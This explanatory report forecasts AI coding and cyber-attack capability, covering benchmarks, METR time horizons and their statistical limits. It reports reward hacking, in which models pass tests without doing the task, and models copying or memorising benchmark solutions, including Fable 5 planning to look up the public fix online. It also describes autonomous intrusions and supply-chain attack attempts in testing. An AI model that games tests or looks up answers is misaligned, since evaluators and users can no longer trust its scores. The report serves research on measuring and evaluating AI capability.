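# Forecasting AI coding ability over the next decade and what it means for software security

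## Coding agents, software flaws and attacks

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal and a code editor to work through a programming task over many steps. Companies and individual programmers use coding agents to write, test and repair software. These agents can also search a program for flaws and work out how an attacker might exploit them, so governments and AI developers now test models for skill at attack as well as programming. Forecasts of both skills over the next decade start from a few years of these test results.

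### From language model to coding agent

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers set during training, not on rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of material, including source code. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. When someone asks the finished model for a function that sorts dates, it produces the code piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the request and the code so far.

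Newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In an update to the previous year's review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) credited these "reasoning models" with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. On its own, a reasoning model still doesn't run the code it writes, so a mistake goes unnoticed until a person tries the program.

A coding agent closes that gap by working in a loop. In the definition in *The End of Code Review* (2026), the model can read and write files, execute commands, run tests and look up documentation, and repeats these actions until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. To fix a reported bug, for example, the agent opens the files that seem relevant, changes a few lines and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the error message is added to the model's input, and the next change takes the error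 into account. Engineers call the software that supplies the tools and runs this loop a scaffold. A better scaffold can raise an agent's score without any change to the model, which complicates every comparison between models.

The loop also lets a person hand over more work. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts earlier code generators, which produced snippets, with agents, which manage the whole job from breaking the task into parts to debugging the result.

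### Why code suits training by trial and reward

Much of the recent gain in coding skill comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, then adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. The hard part is deciding which attempts succeeded. For a conversation or an essay, developers usually collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. This is slow, and the reward model only approximates what people want.

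When a model is trained to write code, a grader or a set of unit tests can replace the reward model entirely, as *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains. Programmers already write unit tests, which are small programs that run one piece of code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. The rule may be as simple as the one in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which rewards an attempt if the code passes all the tests. No person has to look at the attempt, so a developer can repeat the exercise as often as the computing budget allows.

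Progress has been slower on tasks that have no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

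Automatic checking can miss faults because a set of tests covers only the cases its writer thought of. *CodeMidas* (2026) recounts findings that larger sets of tests exposed faulty programs that the original tests had passed, and that the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real programming problems, accepted some incorrect repairs. Training on such tests can teach a model to pass them without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* proposes also scoring the agent's behaviour during the task, because the final test result cannot reliably show whether that behaviour was good.

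Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss security flaws. They mostly imitate users who behave as the program's author expected, and a program with a serious flaw may work perfectly for those users.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a patch as a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a feature. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about or have not yet fixed.

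In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a programmer adds a feature to a document archive that many hospitals use. The new code confirms that a user has logged in but doesn't check whether that user may see the requested document. The tests pass because they only use documents the user is allowed to open. The company ships the feature, and the flaw remains in thousands of installations, perhaps for years. An AI system could just as easily have written the faulty line. Bengio and colleagues warned that coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications.

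If a software company's own staff find a flaw, or an outside researcher reports it privately, the company can prepare a patch before attackers know about it. If an intruder finds the flaw first, the company may learn of it only by investigating a break-in.

Souppaya and Scarfone note that the risk from a vulnerability usually rises once it is public, because attackers become more likely to develop exploits for it. Sometimes the announcement comes before the patch, and customers then wait days, weeks or months for one. A patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it. The hospital may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, or update other software that exchanges data with the archive, and it may have more urgent patches to install. If the company no longer supports the hospital's version, the hospital won't get a patch for it. Until it installs a patch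 or a newer version, the hospital can switch off the vulnerable feature or isolate the archive from the rest of its network. Both measures lower the risk but make the archive less convenient to use. Only a patch or a newer version removes the flaw and leaves the feature working.

Each hospital's safety depends on whether its maintenance schedule lets it install a patch before someone exploits the flaw. By October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure had in some cases shrunk to days. Better coding agents can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches. They help much less when a hospital cannot take its archive offline to install a patch before Sunday night.

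### What attack shares with programming, and where it differs

An exploit is usually one part of a longer operation. An intruder picks a target, studies it from outside and gets in through a vulnerability or another route, such as a stolen password. The first computer the intruder reaches seldom holds what they want, so they learn how the network is laid out and take control of more accounts and machines while keeping their existing access. The operation ends when the intruder achieves their goal, such as copying data or disabling a system, or when a defender notices and cuts off their access.

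Much of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws is close to ordinary programming. Fixing a bug in someone else's program means reading unfamiliar code and working out what it actually does, rather than what its author intended, and searching for vulnerabilities requires the same reading. Exploits, like other programs, tend to fail at first and need debugging. In a long intrusion, as in a large software project, early choices constrain later ones and someone has to keep track of what has been tried. Parts of the work can also be checked by a computer without human help, which is the property that makes code easy to train on. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a benchmark called CyberGym, which scores a model on whether its input triggers a known vulnerability in real software.

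A contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran for AI systems provides direct evidence that coding and security skills overlap. Bengio and colleagues reported that one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. Ability in the two fields has also grown at similar rates. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 on its own security tasks, against 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. These similar rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because general improvement in the models could drive both, and two skills can grow at the same pace while one stays far behind the other.

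The differences between programming and attacking software all make attacking harder. A programmer normally has the source code, documentation and tests, whereas an intruder may see only from outside how a system responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that good results at analysing source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the code is hidden.

An intruder also faces a defender, who may become suspicious and close an account or disconnect a machine. The intruder's knowledge of the network is then out of date, whereas a bug in a program does not change while a programmer looks for it.

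Failure also has worse consequences in an attack than in ordinary coding. A coding agent can run a failing test a hundred times and lose only time and computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect it. If each action carried an independent 2% risk of discovery (a figure chosen only for illustration), an intruder would get through 50 actions unnoticed about 36% of the time. Bengio and colleagues set this against a disadvantage for defenders, who have to find and fix every critical flaw when an attacker may need only one.

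### Where things stand in December 2026

In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that progress is fast and becoming harder to measure, and that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes the testers had not planted. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result shows what they can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

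### The chain of reasoning behind a forecast

A harder question is when an agent could, without human direction, carry out an attack that would take skilled people months of work, though the agent might need far less calendar time. The tests described so far are not enough to answer this, so a forecaster has to estimate it in five steps, and an error in any step carries through to the forecast.

1. Measure what models can do now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the most widely used method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

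2. Fit a trend to the measurements. Researchers take the best models at each date and fit an exponential curve, in which the time horizon doubles every so many months. The answer can move quickly. AISI put the doubling time for its security tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months the following February, and the next two models that it reported on beat both trends.

3. Extend the trend. Ten years contain 15 doublings at the slower of those rates and about 25 at the faster, so the two forecasts end up roughly a thousandfold apart. AISI does not offer its curve for this purpose: it writes that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

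4. Carry the result over to attacks. A forecaster who starts from programming tasks must assume that skill at attack keeps pace. One who starts from security tests avoids that assumption but meets another, since AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises, and AISI states that its evidence does not show how the same abilities would fare against defended, real-world systems.

5. Compare the result with a threshold, a level of ability that a developer or government has defined in advance as the point where stronger precautions apply. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level if, without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets from a high-level goal alone. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out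 that its forthcoming model Astra met this standard, and on the model's release Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, described it as the company's first to do so. Neither condition mentions how long the work would take a person. A forecast in hours of human labour therefore needs one more judgement, about how many hours such an attack is worth, before anyone can compare it with the threshold at all.

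## Coding benchmarks and why they wear out

Forecasts of AI coding ability usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run each new model on the same tasks and publish the share it completes. No coding benchmark has stayed useful for long, so forecasters have to combine scores from different tests to get a trend over several years, and how they combine them affects the shape of that trend.

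### From single functions to whole projects

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python exercises. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. It solves the exercise if the finished function passes a handful of unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the exercises by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of the public code on the internet, which contained answers to many programming puzzles.

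A HumanEval exercise fits on one screen. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real projects instead, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from a bug report or request that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the report and the project's code from just before the fix, and must produce a patch. To get any credit, the patch must pass every test in two hidden sets. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the patch fixes the problem. The second set passes on the old code and checks whether the patch has broken anything those tests cover.

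Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their issue reports were vague or their tests could fail a correct patch. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro followed in 2025 with longer tasks and the same style of grading.

Terminal-Bench, also from 2025, covers tasks other than writing patches. The model receives a written instruction and a live command line, and might have to build a program from source or set up a server. When it stops, tests check the resulting state of the computer. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, returns to patches but sets a higher standard by requiring each patch to be good enough to merge into the real project.

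In the table below, the June 2026 scores for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from R&D World (2026), which compiled them from developers' reports. The June scores for SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and the November score comes from Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Fable and Mythos are the same Anthropic model, but Fable has tighter safeguards.

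| Benchmark | Early score | Latest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 28.8% (Codex, 2021) | above 90% since 2024 |
| SWE-bench | 2.0% (Claude 2, 2023) | developers moved to Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | about 50% (November 2025) | 88.0% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |
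| FrontierCode | 29.3% (Fable 5, June 2026) | 49.1% on version 2.0 (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The two FrontierCode scores come from different versions of the test, so the gap between them doesn't measure improvement.

Even on one version of a benchmark, a score depends on more than the model. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%), but Franzen notes that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. More effort doesn't always help. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the setting below. Safeguards also affect scores. In the tests for Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an older Claude model took over when Fable 5.1 refused a task that looked like biology or hacking. The pair scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.0% if the tasks the older model took over count as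 failures.

### Saturation, leaked answers and faulty tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how benchmarks usually saturate. Scores start near the bottom, climb as models improve, then bunch together near the top, where the differences between models may be noise. SWE-bench Verified is now saturated. At a pass rate of 95% on its 500 tasks, chance alone moves a score by about one percentage point either way. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 no longer has a section on the benchmark. Terminal-Bench is ageing even faster. The best model completed 43.5% of version 3.0 in the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and by September Anthropic was reporting results on version 4.0.

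Leaked answers are harder to spot than saturation because they raise a score without any visible sign. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the official fix. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns for each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number.

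A model can also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes a related problem on a newer test that allows internet access. In the first published results, fewer than 1% of attempts showed signs of reward hacking. Snorkel AI tightened the test after Fable 5, partway through a task, wrote that the work seemed to match a change in the public project and that it would check whether it could read that change online.

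Faulty tasks also distort scores, because their tests can reject correct solutions. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its hidden tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI had at least six engineers audit each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

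The audit casts doubt on the latest scores. OpenAI judged the 82 flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 60 or so of the flawed ones. It may have passed a few by guessing names correctly, but memorization probably explains more. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one case, GPT-5.2 used memorized information about which release of the project had introduced a parameter that the task never mentioned. If Mythos 5 also memorized solutions, they account for much of the climb from the mid-80s to 95.5%.

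In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Later that year it audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review had marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's count is higher partly because it includes tasks with tests so thin that unfinished work can pass. Thin tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can correct a published score without knowing which tasks the model passed.

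### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even if the tests are sound and the model has never seen the answer, a patch that passes may still be one the project wouldn't want. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change submitted for approval.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

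Reviewers disagree, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some rejected patches were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the reported problem.

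The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would be able to respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. But the comparison also favors the models, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the figure of one half may no longer hold for the models of December 2026.

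For a ten-year forecast, the size of this gap matters less than whether it is growing. When METR converted its results into 50% time horizons, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the automatic grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. If every model's horizon shrank by that same factor of six, and task length kept doubling about every four months, the stricter standard would delay each milestone by less than a year. A slower rate of improvement would cause much longer delays over a decade. METR found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the evidence is weak, because the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, when only the record-setting models are included.

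### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has quickened on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

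For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted them to the early data only, checked how well they predicted later results, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than fitting every curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

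All measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, best described those three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

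A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. On this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of work. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up at all. WeirdML is weak evidence for this account because only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

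### Scores without a scale

The discussion so far assumes that a bend in the curve comes from a change in the models, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it may come from the tests. A model that scores higher on a benchmark is probably better, but scores can't show how fast models are improving, because equal differences in score don't stand for equal improvements. A pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but that doesn't make the first pupil 50% better.

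The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to build a proper scale. It models a score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. Say a model moves from half a unit below a benchmark's difficulty to half a unit above it. With α at 1, its score rises from 38% to 62%. With α at 2, the same improvement takes it from 27% to 73%. The index can allow for this, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts that, and without the assumption the spacing between models could be almost anything.

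Lewis then offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's task collection similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores start rising faster at about the point where models finish the short set. Steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration if the later tests separated models more sharply than the earlier ones. If that happened in both cases, the two measures share a flaw and so don't confirm each other.

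Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data. WeirdML doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. Lewis would expect a straight line there because it is a single benchmark rather than several joined together, and anyone who thinks the gains came from training on checkable tasks would also expect one.

### Human working time as a scale

One response is to measure tasks by how long they take people instead of counting correct answers. Lee points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores on different benchmarks, whereas an hour means the same thing on each. Time also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours, which is 5,400 times as long.

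Lewis grants all that and calls time horizons perhaps the best attempt so far, but the hours are misleading when read as amounts of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If those times measured capability directly, one routine update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in ability would produce an exponential curve in hours. The hours also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired programmers on tasks taken from METR's code, though Lewis thinks such differences mostly move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

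These objections weaken claims that AI is "accelerating" more than they weaken a forecast about months-long attacks. That forecast is about when models can finish jobs of a certain length, so human working time is the natural unit and no unit of intelligence is required. Lewis also warns that extending the trend to a chosen number of hours doesn't settle whether a model that reaches that number on tidy test tasks can do the real work it stands for.

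## Measuring models by the length of the tasks they complete

AI agents can often do each step of a job but still fail to string the steps together. The time horizon is meant to measure this weakness. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the time a human expert took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR could therefore summarize a model's results on many different tasks as a single number of hours.

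The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up.

### Timing people, then running the model

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite used for the published figures from January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. Most concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

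METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them. It gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is 4.3 hours. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead.

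The researchers then connect a model to a scaffold, adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and launch six independent runs on each task in the main set. Every run has a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may read and write. Afterwards, software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking and rescore any that contain it.

This leaves a success rate for each task. The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length:

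P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, the prediction depends only on the ratio of t to h. A task twice as long as the horizon gets the same predicted success rate whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

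The researchers fit the curve to each model's results by finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task from a large family counts for less, so that twenty variations on one exercise don't have as much influence as twenty unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, the researchers draw random samples from the task families, tasks and runs, refit the curve to each sample and measure how much h varies.

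### A worked example

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Those two points are enough to calculate how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A success rate of 80% requires σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = log 4, or about 1.39. Getting from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Over that distance x falls from 1.39 to 0, so it falls by about 0.41 per doubling, and that is β when the logarithms in the formula are to base 2. The rest of the curve follows:

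| Length of task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a tenth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate leaves out most of the information.

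The last row is a projection. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the data don't show how Opus 4.6 would do on a month's work. Its success rate might level off above 17%, or it might be practically zero.

### What a 50% chance means

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With that pattern, repeated attempts would be unlikely to raise the share of tasks solved much above two thirds. If the model instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, running it three times would produce at least one success in 87.5% of cases.

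The same thing happens across the whole suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, all of a model's runs on a task should have the same result about 60% of the time. They actually agreed 83% of the time. Much of what the formula treats as luck is a stable difference between tasks that a given model can do and tasks that it can't, even though both take people equally long.

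Many uses need success rates far above 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a note for METR that some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Nobody can measure a horizon at 99%. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Extending the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure reflects the formula more than the model's ability.

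Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because it is calculated from the same two numbers, h and β, as the 50% horizon. The two horizons have followed very similar trends so far, and METR expects the same of higher success rates. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but users can't work out from it how many months a dependable agent lags behind the 50% horizon.

### How fast the horizon doubles

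As of March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and recalculated the doubling time from three starting dates.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
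| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The figure of 196 days in the right-hand column relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which nobody ran on the new tasks.)

With either set of tasks, the doubling time roughly halves as the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024. That looks like acceleration, though a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly without any change in the models. It fell from about five and a half months to a little over four (131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161). The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the larger suite an improvement overall.

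By May 2026 these tasks, too, had become too short to measure the models reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, citing the news site The Information: the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

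A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between January's estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The update therefore supports the faster recent pace but isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

It also tested work where feedback is slow or success is a matter of judgement. Models designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore describes progress on work that a program can mark. A long attack would involve both kinds of work. A program can check whether an exploit runs, but an intruder may not learn for weeks whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

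### The shortage of long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build, and skilled people then have to spend days completing them. The January suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. As a result, the 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR. Cotra adds that, of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

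The interval stretches so far upwards because a horizon depends on where a model begins to fail. If the model still passes many of the longest tasks in the suite, the researchers have little evidence of how much longer tasks must get before its success rate falls.

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can move a model's horizon by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated every horizon without the public tasks in case models had seen them in training. Most changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by nearly five hours, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of four public research-engineering problems. Its predecessor had solved those problems in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 solved them in 86% to 100%. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model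 had memorized them. More likely, Opus 4.6 is unusually good at making programs run faster and models train better.

Kwa accepts that no single horizon is precise, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The method can still be defended because the trend covers a much wider range than the errors do. Between GPT-2 and the models of early 2026, the horizon grew from seconds to hours, a factor of many thousands, so an error of a factor of two in either direction hardly changes the slope. This argument works well for the average pace since 2019, but less well for the pace of the last year or two, which depends on a few models near the top of the suite's range, where the errors are largest.

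### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's length as known, although many of the lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid timing. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

To see how much these errors matter, METR compared estimates with timings on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, which could itself only be approximated. Individual timed attempts weren't much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three.

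Random errors of this size probably inflate the horizons of models that pass the longest tasks, since tasks tend to reach the top of the list partly because someone overestimated their length. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and projecting the relation back to zero noise. The correction cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It is rough, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for most of their length.

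Another error has the opposite effect, making the horizons too short. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up on a task after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), included the failed attempts, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

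ErnestScribbler then calculated how uncertainty in the human times affected the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

An error that overstates the length of every task by the same factor moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. Even a factor of 2.3 amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or between four and five months of progress at recent rates.

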